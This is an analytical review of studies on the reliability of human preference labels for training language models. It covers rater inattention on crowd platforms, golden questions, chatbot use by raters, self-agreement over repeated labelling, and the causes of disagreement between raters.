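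The MTurk figure overstates inattention, though, because respondents counted as high-quality only if nobody else in the sample shared their location. Only 53% of the MTurk group met this requirement. Shared locations may mean that one person is running several accounts, which is fraud rather than inattention.

Differences in pay don't explain the gaps, because Kay paid the same amount everywhere and Douglas and colleagues paid $0.96 on each of these three platforms. The platforms also share some workers. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, 43% of MTurk respondents said they also used Prolific repeatedly.

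Screening is a more likely cause. Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022), several of whom work for CloudResearch, report in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* that the company had assessed about 165,000 MTurk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them as low-quality. Workers' motives may matter too. In the first study by Peer and colleagues, about 41% of MTurk respondents called the site their main source of income, compared with 8% on Prolific. The worst data came from MTurk workers who depended on the site for income but spent few hours a week on it.

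So inattention can be severe enough to reverse a survey's findings, and a buyer's choice of platform can largely determine how much inattention they get. But preference labels are not necessarily this bad. A survey respondent typically works for ten minutes for a researcher they will never deal with again, while a contracted rater has detailed instructions, a vendor who can end the contract, and sometimes a time limit on each task. MTurk's failure rates are almost no guide to the attentiveness of highly paid specialists, but they are more relevant to datasets that academics collected cheaply from anonymous crowds. Prolific's good record may not carry over to labelling either, because comparing two long technical answers takes far more effort than answering a survey question about whether you talk a lot.

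### Golden questions on real preference pairs

Liu and colleagues tested attention in preference labeling directly in their work on golden questions. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, and each person judged nine pairs of responses from a public dataset on safety, choosing the response less likely to harm or offend society. For the seven ordinary pairs, the researchers chose fairly clear-cut ones, where a reward model gave the dataset's recorded choice a probability above 90%.

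The other two pairs were checks. For 45 raters, these were golden questions, the pairs a reward model was most certain about, with a probability above 99.99%. The other 45 raters saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Raters who got both checks right earned a bonus. The table gives the raters' accuracy, which is how often they matched the dataset's label on the seven ordinary pairs.

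| Type of check | Raters who passed both | Raters who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed questions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated careful raters from careless ones more sharply, as one would expect if raters can spot an instructed question and relax on everything else. The result favours golden questions but doesn't establish that they are better, because the four-point difference between the two gaps is smaller than its margin of error. With 45 raters in each version and seven ordinary pairs per rater, that margin is about 10 points, even if each version's raters split evenly between passing and failing.

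The accuracies also limit how many labels could have been random clicks. A random click matches the dataset half the time, so an error rate of 18.9% among raters who failed a golden question could come from at most 38% random labels. For raters who passed, the maximum is about 16%. The true shares are probably lower, because some of the errors look like honest disagreement. In one ordinary pair, about ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material, the first response said there were no legal ways, while the second gave several suggestions, including using works in the public domain. A careful rater could find the second just as safe as the first.

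Golden questions have the same weakness when they touch on values. A reward model selects them after learning from earlier raters, so someone with unusual but sincere views about harm can fail them just like someone who didn't read the responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the model's selection. A company could also choose pairs in which one response is off-topic or garbled, since political and moral views shouldn't affect those judgements. It would need many such pairs, because raters can learn to recognise a small set. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few dozen and a hundred.

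### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

A rater can now use a chatbot to pass a golden question without reading it. The first measurements of chatbot use among crowd workers date from 2023. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid 44 MTurk workers to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, checked its results against records of the workers' keystrokes, and estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33–46% of the summaries. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) reported a rate of about a third among 168 workers on Prolific. Both studies used a task that is laborious for people but easy to do with a chatbot, so the rates for other kinds of work at the time may well have been lower.

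By the summer of 2025, suspected chatbot use was far more common on MTurk than on Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy and recorded their typing, pasting and tab switching. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk, but could not confirm who had used a chatbot. In a Prolific group asked not to use AI, they detected none. When they disabled copy and paste on MTurk, the quality of the answers fell.

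Kay also asked survey respondents directly whether they were a large language model. In the open MTurk sample, 37% said yes and another 27% answered "English", perhaps because they thought the question was about which language they spoke. On Connect, everyone said no. A "yes" could come from a chatbot or from a person who agrees with everything, so the 37% is a poor estimate of chatbot use.

All these figures come from surveys or writing tasks. A preference label needs only a click, so a careless rater can choose at random without a chatbot. Pasting two long responses into a chatbot becomes worth the effort when the employer checks the labels or asks for written reasons, so stricter checks could push some raters from random clicking to chatbots. The checks would then stop working, since chatbots, as Xu and Malkin note, pass typical attention and comprehension questions, arguably more reliably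 than people do.

Chatbot answers are also less varied than people's and biased in consistent directions. Raters who use chatbots would therefore show high self-agreement and high between-rater agreement, as careful raters with similar values would. Low effort would be causing systematic errors, and the company would be paying human rates for AI preferences.

### Who is left after screening

Removing careless raters can change the make-up of the pool. One CloudResearch service, for example, recruits from MTurk with or without a filter for such raters. Peer and colleagues used it without the filter in their first study, where 33% of its respondents were women, and with the filter in their second, where 53% were. The share of women in their direct MTurk samples barely changed, from 34% to 36%. Black respondents made up 7% of the filtered sample and 18% of the direct MTurk sample from the same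 month.

Filtering workers also changes the political makeup of the pool. Douglas and colleagues compared unfiltered MTurk respondents with respondents from the same pool whom CloudResearch had approved. Strong Democrats made up 46% of the unfiltered group and 26% of the filtered group, while strong Republicans made up 22% and 12%. When asked which party they would vote for in a hypothetical state election, 68% of the unfiltered group and 56% of the filtered group chose the Democrats. With so many fewer strong partisans, the filtered group might well judge the two responses about voter identification differently. Age changes too. The reliable Master workers in Shimoni and Axelrod's main experiment were 45 years old on average, and workers without restrictions were 33.

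Part of this shift may not be real, because people who answer without reading the questions also answer the demographic ones that way. In Kay's open MTurk sample, respondents who called themselves Democrats were no less likely than others to call themselves Republicans. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, 7% of MTurk respondents said they were transgender, compared with 1–2% on the other platforms, which suggests that many of the MTurk answers were false. Where careless respondents' reported demographics are false, filtering out these respondents removes noise and may hardly change the pool's real mix of values.

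To find out which is happening, a company needs information about who its raters are from outside the careless session, such as their sign-up details, and it needs to see whom the filter removed. Esch and colleagues warn that Pollfish, a survey platform that recruits mainly phone users, discards responses by algorithm and doesn't show them to researchers, so it could exclude particular groups without anyone noticing. If a filter removes more of one group, the company can give that group's remaining raters more weight, as long as enough attentive ones are left.

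## Studies that ask the same rater twice

A rater who passes every attention check may still label the same pair differently the second time they see it. Survey respondents can be inconsistent in the same way. In a 1964 study of public opinion, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly correlated on several political issues. Many people answered as if at random, which suggested that they had no stable opinion on the issue. Such answers are called non-attitudes.

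In their critique of RLHF, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on this research to explain that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the distribution of answers. Answers given without an opinion, called non-attitudes, don't predict what people do and don't fit with their answers to related questions.

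People who care about a question can also give unstable answers, because they often hold conflicting considerations about it and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference, because the person forms it while answering. In one well-known type of experiment, people choose A over B but then score B higher.

A company should treat label changes that come from a weak preference differently from those that come from having no preference. Averaging repeated labels would reveal the weak preference of a rater who picks A 75% of the time, but there is nothing to find if the rater has no preference. Careless raters also change their labels, so a company can't tell the cause from a changed label alone.

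### Relabelling after two weeks

Few labelling projects measure self-agreement. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, and found only 56 that reported it. The share among labelling studies must be higher than 0.07%, since many papers in the archive involve no labelling. More than half of the 56 came from machine translation. The interviews by Harvey and colleagues suggest that many teams never consider measuring self-agreement. One researcher said, "Like, check over your own work? I don't know that that's ever been done."

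Even studies that measure self-agreement often repeat items within a single session, when raters may remember their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two earlier studies that compared different intervals between ratings, and both found that self-agreement fell as the interval grew.

Abercrombie and colleagues recruited crowdworkers on Prolific, all with a 100% approval rate, for four labelling tasks of 50 items each. They ran each task twice, two weeks apart. Of the 30 people who started, 16 completed both rounds of every task.

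| Task | Self-agreement | Between-rater agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this message offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 points |
| Is this message positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 points |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 points |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 points |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 points |

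Raters contradicted themselves on about a quarter of the items. That probably overstates the rate for ordinary material, because the researchers chose items that earlier raters had disagreed on.

The gap between self-agreement and between-rater agreement, which estimates stable differences between raters, is small for the offensive messages. By the coin-flip formula, 74.4% self-agreement and a gap of 6.1 points mean that two fully attentive raters would disagree on about 12% of these messages. The actual raters disagreed on 32%. Most of the disagreement on a topic where one would expect values to matter therefore came from labels that the raters themselves didn't repeat. The largest gap was on whether one sentence follows from another, which political views should hardly affect. (With 50 items per task, each gap has a margin of error of roughly 6 or 7 points, so only the 14-point one is clearly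 above zero.)

The low self-agreement came from the whole group, not from a few careless people. The 16 raters each repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their labels, while someone clicking at random on all four tasks would repeat about 42%. With 200 items each, chance alone would produce much of that spread even if all 16 were equally consistent. Either everyone lapsed in attention at a similar rate, or the items themselves made people waver. Abercrombie and colleagues concede that inattention may explain some of the inconsistency, and their raters were probably more diligent than most because they all came back for every task.

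They had hoped that comparing the two kinds of agreement would also separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers in the field read the items and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two researchers often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.47 on one task and between 0.02 and 0.26 on the others. The marks they settled on after discussion didn't predict either kind of agreement.

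### Careful people who change their minds

Studies of small groups who had good reason to pay attention show how much raters' scores still change without obvious carelessness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had eight people from a university community rate how similar two responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some pairs were identical responses, included as an attention check, and the raters gave these the top score 46 times out of 48. Each rater also saw three earlier pairs again, with the two responses in reverse order. They gave the same score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no score moved by more than one point.

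Two different raters gave scores more than one point apart in 16–22% of comparisons. These attentive raters therefore differed consistently in how they used the scale or what they counted as similar. But the repeats came within the same session, so raters may have been more consistent because they remembered their first scores.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, found similar figures for a matter of taste. Two raters judged, among other things, whether sentences were annoying. Of 80 hidden repeats, one rater gave the same label to 61 (76%) and the other to 67 (84%). One of them also labelled two batches on different days, and found 5.6% of recent sentences annoying in one and 10.0% in the other. The rate was flat within each batch, which suggests a change of mood or standard between the days more than growing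 fatigue.

Self-agreement can be far lower when the categories need interpretation, even for an expert. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one reader divide three Sumerian myths into episodes and give each episode one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The reader had written the scheme and applied it to each myth three times, from five weeks to ten months apart. The reader divided the myths in much the same places each time, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73 between readings, but was much less consistent in choosing functions, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29.

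Carelessness is a poor explanation for the reader's low self-agreement, because a careless reader would have moved the divisions too. Unfamiliarity with the scheme is also ruled out. In two of the myths, the reader tended to go through much the same functions each time but start them one step earlier or later. The study covers only one person doing an unusual task, but it shows that someone who reads closely can still have low self-agreement when applying loose categories.

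### The same comparison three days later

Repeated preference labels are harder to find. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small set. The participants, recruited on Prolific, had an unusually direct stake in the answers because they compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

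| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The scale had five points, including "about the same", so a rater clicking at random would pick the original side about 40% of the time. Some of the 24 changes may have been moves to a tie rather than reversals. The margin of error is about 11 percentage points for the overall figure and about 22 for the difference between the two rows, even before accounting for the fact that the same ten people supplied all the comparisons.

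With that caution, the pattern is consistent with close calls causing much of the instability. Close calls are a weaker explanation for the 12 strong preferences that raters did not repeat. Those raters may have had a lapse of attention on one of the two occasions, or by the second they may have wanted something different from an answer to an old question.

The researchers responded by training and testing their reward model only on "much better" labels. This kept 291 of the 673 judgements that favoured one side, and based on the figures above, raters would still not repeat about a quarter of those. It also removed mild preferences, which may be the only ones people have on many everyday requests.

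### Near-repeats in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to search two existing datasets for similar prompts that the same person had scored. PRISM contains people's conversations with chatbots and their scores for the responses, from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be for a chatbot to comply with various prompts, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted two scores as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By that measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Two scores drawn at random from the whole scale would be that far apart 72% of the time.

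Neither percentage measures how often raters contradict themselves. Almost all of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater scored two different responses and may have been right to score them differently. The rate for identical responses is at least 9.5%, which is what it would be if all 683 pairs had identical responses. The paper doesn't say how many did, so the exact rate can't be calculated.

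In a robustness check on a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, the inconsistency rate was 55%. The rate was about the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which suggests that most of these pairs also compared different responses.

The PluriHarms figure has a related problem. It is based on seven pairs of prompts, which one researcher compared. The researcher judged that the prompts in three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and that one prompt was more harmful than the other in each of the remaining four. The last column of the table counts how often a rater's scores for an equivalent pair differed by more than 30 points, and how often a rater scored the less harmful prompt in the other pairs as more harmful by over 15 points.

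| Pair of prompts | Expected scores | Average scores | Strongly inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | Equal | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding flaws in closed-source software | Equal | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | Equal | 80 and 65 | 24% |
| Winning the trust of under-12s, or of teenagers, online | First higher | 86 and 80 | 3% |
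| A school's grade records, or its pupils' personal details | Second higher | 28 and 51 | 7% |
| Cruelty to a cat, mild or graphic | Second higher | 68 and 74 | 10% |
| Objects used for self-injury, with or without a safety reason | Second higher | 63 and 68 | 11% |

In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researcher expected. Not counting these pairs as inconsistent reduces the inconsistency rate from 35.7% to about 20%.

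Some of the prompts treated as equivalent may also differ in meaning. One reactor prompt asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored them 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat that as a reaction to wording, but the average score was also 15 points lower for the second prompt, so many people seem to have found it less alarming. Random carelessness would not lower one prompt's average. The software prompts are better evidence of instability, because their average scores are almost the same but 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points.

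### Who sorted the 44 repeated items

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 strictest PRISM cases, in which the prompt, the response and the model were identical but the scores still differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences and one as a real but unsettled opinion. They classified the other four as measurement artefacts, meaning that the rater seemed confused or had not read the response.

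The researchers did this sorting themselves. They don't state how many took part or how often they agreed, and they acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently. The two experts in the study by Abercrombie and colleagues often disagreed when they tried to sort items by nearly the same distinctions.

| Type of exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Artefact | Unsettled opinion |
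|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion, taste or advice | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The strong link between the type of exchange and the classification results largely from how Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases, though they see it as evidence that their categories are meaningful. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange. If not, and the response was clearly good, they usually called the inconsistency a non-attitude, so greetings were almost certain to be placed in that category. Only four of the 44 cases concerned ethics or politics, so this sample is weak support for their broader argument that missing preferences are most troublesome on questions of value.

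The scheme also has no category for inattention to an ordinary response. Ghafouri and colleagues inferred that a rater hadn't read the response only when it was an obvious failure, such as a chatbot repeating the user's question, and the rater scored it too generously. One rater gave a repeated question 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. An equally careless score would have counted as a non-attitude if the response were a correct factual answer, or as a constructed preference if it were a debatable answer about politics. We therefore can't tell from the 57% and 32% how many of the inconsistencies came from low effort.

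The paper's most striking example has the same ambiguity. One rater saw a user's "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. The rater may have had no preference about greetings and entered a number because the task required one. But someone who thought the greeting perfectly good and moved the slider carelessly could have produced the same scores. A score of 50, which recurs in several of the paper's examples, could come from a rater who had no view or, if the slider started in the middle, from one who never moved it.

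The surrounding conversation may also affect scores. PRISM's raters scored responses as they chatted, so the same "You're welcome!" could follow useful advice one time and useless advice another. One rater gave a reply like this 100 and then 50, and may have been scoring the advice.

### Does inattention explain the inconsistency?

Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that their raters were simply careless by saying that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on unambiguous items. However, they present no figures for those raters. Passing the usual checks would also be weak evidence of attention, because many careless survey respondents pass them.

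They also argue that inconsistency can't all be random, because it depends on the content and wording of the prompt. In the table, it does vary by prompt. Only 5% of raters were strongly inconsistent about Goldman Sachs, compared with 22% and 24% on the two technical pairs. Random clicking at the same rate on every prompt would not produce this difference, but satisficing would, because people are more likely to settle for a quick answer when a question is hard. Anyone can easily see that asking where a chief executive went to college is harmless. Judging a request about boron levels in a reactor takes effort or expertise, and a rater who lacks either might guess.

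Ghafouri and colleagues' harm ratings provide less direct evidence than the repeated items do. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied across all the prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this variance by the variance expected from a random selection of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means the rater scored prompts on the same theme similarly, while random answering gives a ratio of about 1. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half's. Across raters, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm score was −0.65.

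This ratio is a doubtful measure of inconsistency because no prompt appears twice. If a theme includes both a harmless question about public information and a request for a child's personal details, a careful rater should score them very differently, which raises the ratio.

Random answering might explain the 13-point gap. Random scores on a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50, so careless raters would appear more lenient whenever the prompts are mostly harmful. The 14 prompts in the table average 55. If they are typical, the gap means that the more consistent half averages about 62 and the less consistent half about 49, close to the average for random scores.

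But half of the raters cannot have been answering at random, because the Goldman Sachs prompts would then have averaged at least 25, and they averaged 6. Even if every attentive rater gave those prompts a zero, at most 12% of the scores could have been random. If all the random scores came from the less consistent half of raters, about a quarter of that half's scores would be random, which would lower its average by about 3 points. Carelessness may have been more common on harder prompts. On the four pairs with an expected direction, scores were more than 15 points apart in the wrong direction in 7.9% of cases. Random scores would be that far apart in the wrong direction 36% of the time, so at most 22% of answers overall could have been random, enough to explain about 5 of the 13 points.

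A more direct test would separate harmless prompts from harmful ones. If random answers are pulling scores towards the middle, the less consistent raters should score harmful prompts lower than other raters do and harmless prompts higher. If they are more lenient, they should score both lower, though a careless habit of dragging the slider to the left could also produce that result. Ghafouri and colleagues report only the overall averages.

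The limits of the scale may also explain part of the gap, because a rater who scores every harmful prompt close to 100 has little room to vary. The percentages in the table partly fit this explanation. Strong inconsistency was rarest for the pairs with the lowest and highest scores, but the reactor pair had high scores and the most inconsistency.

Dividing by the rater's own overall variance only partly solves the problem. Suppose a lenient rater scores three prompts about violence at 60, 75 and 90, and three about office life at 0, 10 and 20. A strict rater makes the same judgements but adds 40 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100, which gives 100, 100 and 100 for violence and 40, 50 and 60 for office life. The ratio of variance within a topic to overall variance averages about 0.12 for the lenient rater and 0.06 for the strict one. The strict rater looks almost twice as consistent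 only because the cap of 100 hides the differences between the violence scores.

So inattention and the ceiling can both contribute to the link between inconsistency and leniency, but random answering alone leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the rest may come from a real difference in values between strict and lenient raters. If so, a company that removed raters with high ratios would make its harm labels stricter while believing it was only removing noise.

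### How filtering changes the majority

To show the practical effect, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the result for 18.6% of prompts, but it is unclear how they calculated this figure. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The paper doesn't give the total number of prompts, so 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91, or 28 (17 plus 11) out of about 150. If the total was about 150, removing inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts.

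The filter also discards every rater above the median, not just a few unreliable people. Verdicts on prompts near the 50-point threshold could change with any smaller pool of raters. A fair comparison would remove half of the raters at random and count how many verdicts changed, but the paper reports no such test. The researchers also did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Background and politics as predictors

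If particular kinds of people caused the inconsistency, a company could screen them out. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the PluriHarms ratio from 97 raters' age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and psychological traits. None of these had a clear effect. For example, each step on the political views scale changed the ratio by an estimated 0.015 (standard error 0.012), compared with a typical ratio of around 0.87. A similar analysis of PRISM also found little effect.

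Differences between themes accounted for about half of the variance the model left unexplained, while differences between raters accounted for only about a tenth. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small group of careless raters spoiled otherwise good data, and it is consistent with the narrow range of self-agreement among the 16 crowdworkers. Some of the variation between themes may arise because some themes mix mild prompts with severe ones.

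Politics could still influence labels despite this result. The ratio measures how much one person's scores vary, not which way they lean, so a conservative and a progressive could disagree about every prompt and both have low ratios. The result also doesn't rule out inattention, since careless raters may have different backgrounds.

### Swapping a rater's choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether raters would notice if someone changed their label. The experiment adapts a method from psychology in which researchers ask people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swap the photographs, and ask them to explain their choice. In the original study, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness".

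Wu had 50 people on Prolific compare pairs of chatbot responses and explain each choice on the next page. In four of each person's comparisons, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. The page didn't identify the response by letter or show the other one. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus as the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

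Wu argues that the experiment undermines the assumption that preference labels reflect stable preferences, but a participant could miss the swap even if the original label was correct. Participants had both responses on the screen when they chose, and the researcher changed the display only afterwards. To notice the change, they had to remember which text they had chosen, read the new page closely and be willing to say that it was wrong. Someone who had judged the two answers well might still forget their wording a moment later.

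Testing whether the original labels were stable would require showing raters both responses again and asking for a new choice. Wu's results suggest that some original judgements persisted, because some participants who reported no swap gave reasons that matched the response they had really chosen. Overall, 40% showed some sign of awareness, and nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation in a later questionnaire. Wu argues that unreported awareness makes no practical difference, because the wrong label would enter the data anyway. That argument would apply to a labelling system that recorded the wrong choice and asked raters to confirm it, but ordinary labelling involves no swap.

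The experiment also can't separate careless raters from careful ones with constructed preferences. Someone who clicked without reading would miss the swap, but so would someone who read both responses, formed a mild preference and trusted what the page showed. Another of Wu's figures is more relevant to inattention. Participants matched the labels in the original dataset, an early Anthropic collection, only 56.1% of the time, and random clicking would match 50%. Anthropic's researchers had matched their own raters about 63% of the time. If attentive participants would also have matched at that rate, only about half of the choices were attentive. The comparison is loose, though, because the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

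The swaps do cast doubt on the value of written reasons. Companies may ask raters to explain their labels to discourage careless clicking or to learn why they disagree. But Wu's participants wrote explanations for choices they had not made, and these were no shorter than their genuine explanations and took no less time to write.

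## Studies of disagreement between raters

Few dataset builders show a rater the same pair twice, but many collect labels from several raters for each pair. They therefore usually publish agreement between raters.

### Agreement in preference datasets

Agreement was low in the best-known early datasets, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, where the company's researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that about 30 regular workers did the high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from the freelance site Upwork, and half were MTurk workers with "Master" status, the group that did well on Shimoni and Axelrod's attention checks. But the MTurk workers supplied 80–85% of the comparisons from these 30 or so workers in a typical week, and they were paid per task, which encouraged them to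 work quickly.

Two datasets from 2024 have several labels for each pair of responses. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released the individual labels and calculated a weighted kappa, which penalizes large differences on the rating scale more than small ones.

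In newer studies, agreement between raters ranges from near chance to almost perfect. *AttuneBench* (2026) covers emotional intelligence, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) the persuasiveness of arguments, and *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) conversations about dementia care. *TaP* (2025) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cover general requests. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) relabelled part of Anthropic's data in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*.

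| Labels | Year | Between-rater agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 63% (researchers against raters) |
| MultiPref | 2024 | Weighted kappa 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Weighted kappa 0.39 |
| Anthropic pairs relabelled by Dsouza and Kovatchev | 2025 | 59%, weighted kappa 0.40 |
| *TaP* | 2025 | Nearly 80% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Weighted kappa 0.89, after filtering |
| *AttuneBench* | 2026 | 58%, kappa −0.02 to 0.23 |
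| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 2026 | 56% |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | 2026 | Fleiss' kappa 0.52 |

The agreement percentages aren't directly comparable, because some interfaces let raters declare a tie. Agreement also depends on which pairs raters compare. In the dementia-care study, kappa reached 0.78 on one of the easier comparisons. Passing attention checks doesn't guarantee agreement, since the raters who agreed 56% of the time on persuasiveness had all passed two checks.

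We can learn little about HelpSteer3-Preference's raters from its 0.89, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after filtering out disagreement. They collected three to five labels per pair on a six-point scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, kept the three labels that agreed most, and discarded the pair if any two of those three were more than two points apart. Three people picking at random from the six options would pass this filter 28% of the time, and their surviving labels would have a weighted kappa of about 0.83.

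The unfiltered figures are more informative. In the coin-flip model of inattention, if all raters want the same thing and the two responses win equally often, kappa equals θ², the chance that both raters are paying attention. MultiPref's kappa of 0.27 would then mean that raters chose at random on 48% of pairs, and HelpSteer2's 0.39 would mean 38%. MultiPref recruited its raters from Prolific. The experiment by Liu and colleagues did too, and even the people who failed a golden question in it chose at random on at most 38% of pairs. So inattention is unlikely to explain all of MultiPref's disagreement. Some of it probably comes from pairs where the two responses are about equally good, and from raters who agree on the winner but not on the margin.

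### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues then asked why raters disagreed. They selected pairs on which raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read 100 of them from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
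|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Advice on a gold or silver necklace, in 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in writing | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for readers with different backgrounds | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
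| Safety | Whether any physical discipline of a pet is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum that one model attempts and the other calls impossible | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | Two objections to a question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
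| Errors in the responses | Two conflicting answers to a question about number theory | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes of disagreement, so each column adds up to about 160%. If the percentages come from the 100 pairs in each dataset, the largest have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Most of the differences in values on this list are matters of style. Length appears in 38% and 44% of disputed pairs in the two datasets, before counting format, taste and complexity. Political and moral views are more likely to matter in disputes over safety and refusals. These make up 20–41% of disputed pairs in MultiPref, depending on how much the categories overlap, and at most 4% in HelpSteer2. MultiPref's share is probably higher because it includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

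Raters with different morals may still have few moral disputes if the responses they compare give them little to disagree about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country differed widely when offered responses written to reflect contrasting values. For example, one person grieving a loss may want a reply that affirms their faith while another wants a secular one.

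Ordinary sampling from language models rarely offers that choice. When the researchers drew four responses to a prompt, on average 15% of the sets included one that favoured traditional over secular values, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%. A company that sampled responses this way would presumably see more disputes over values, even with the same raters.

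### Would the list of causes reveal carelessness?

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* estimates that fewer than a quarter of disagreements are pure error. That estimate comes from this work and depends on the last row of the table. Zhang and colleagues call the class in that row "annotation errors" in their abstract, but they describe it as mistakes in the responses, such as false statements, which raters may miss or judge more or less harshly. Their list has no category for a rater who clicked without reading, so the 14% and 24% don't measure inattention, and its true share could be higher or lower.

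The method would also tend to hide inattention. The researchers assigned the causes afterwards by reading the two responses, and two responses to the same request nearly always differ in length, format or tone. If three raters preferred the short answer about necklaces and a fourth clicked on the long one by accident, a reader would see a plausible dispute about length. Applying the same list of causes to pairs on which all raters agreed would help. If 38% of those pairs also differed notably in length, length would not explain why raters disagreed.

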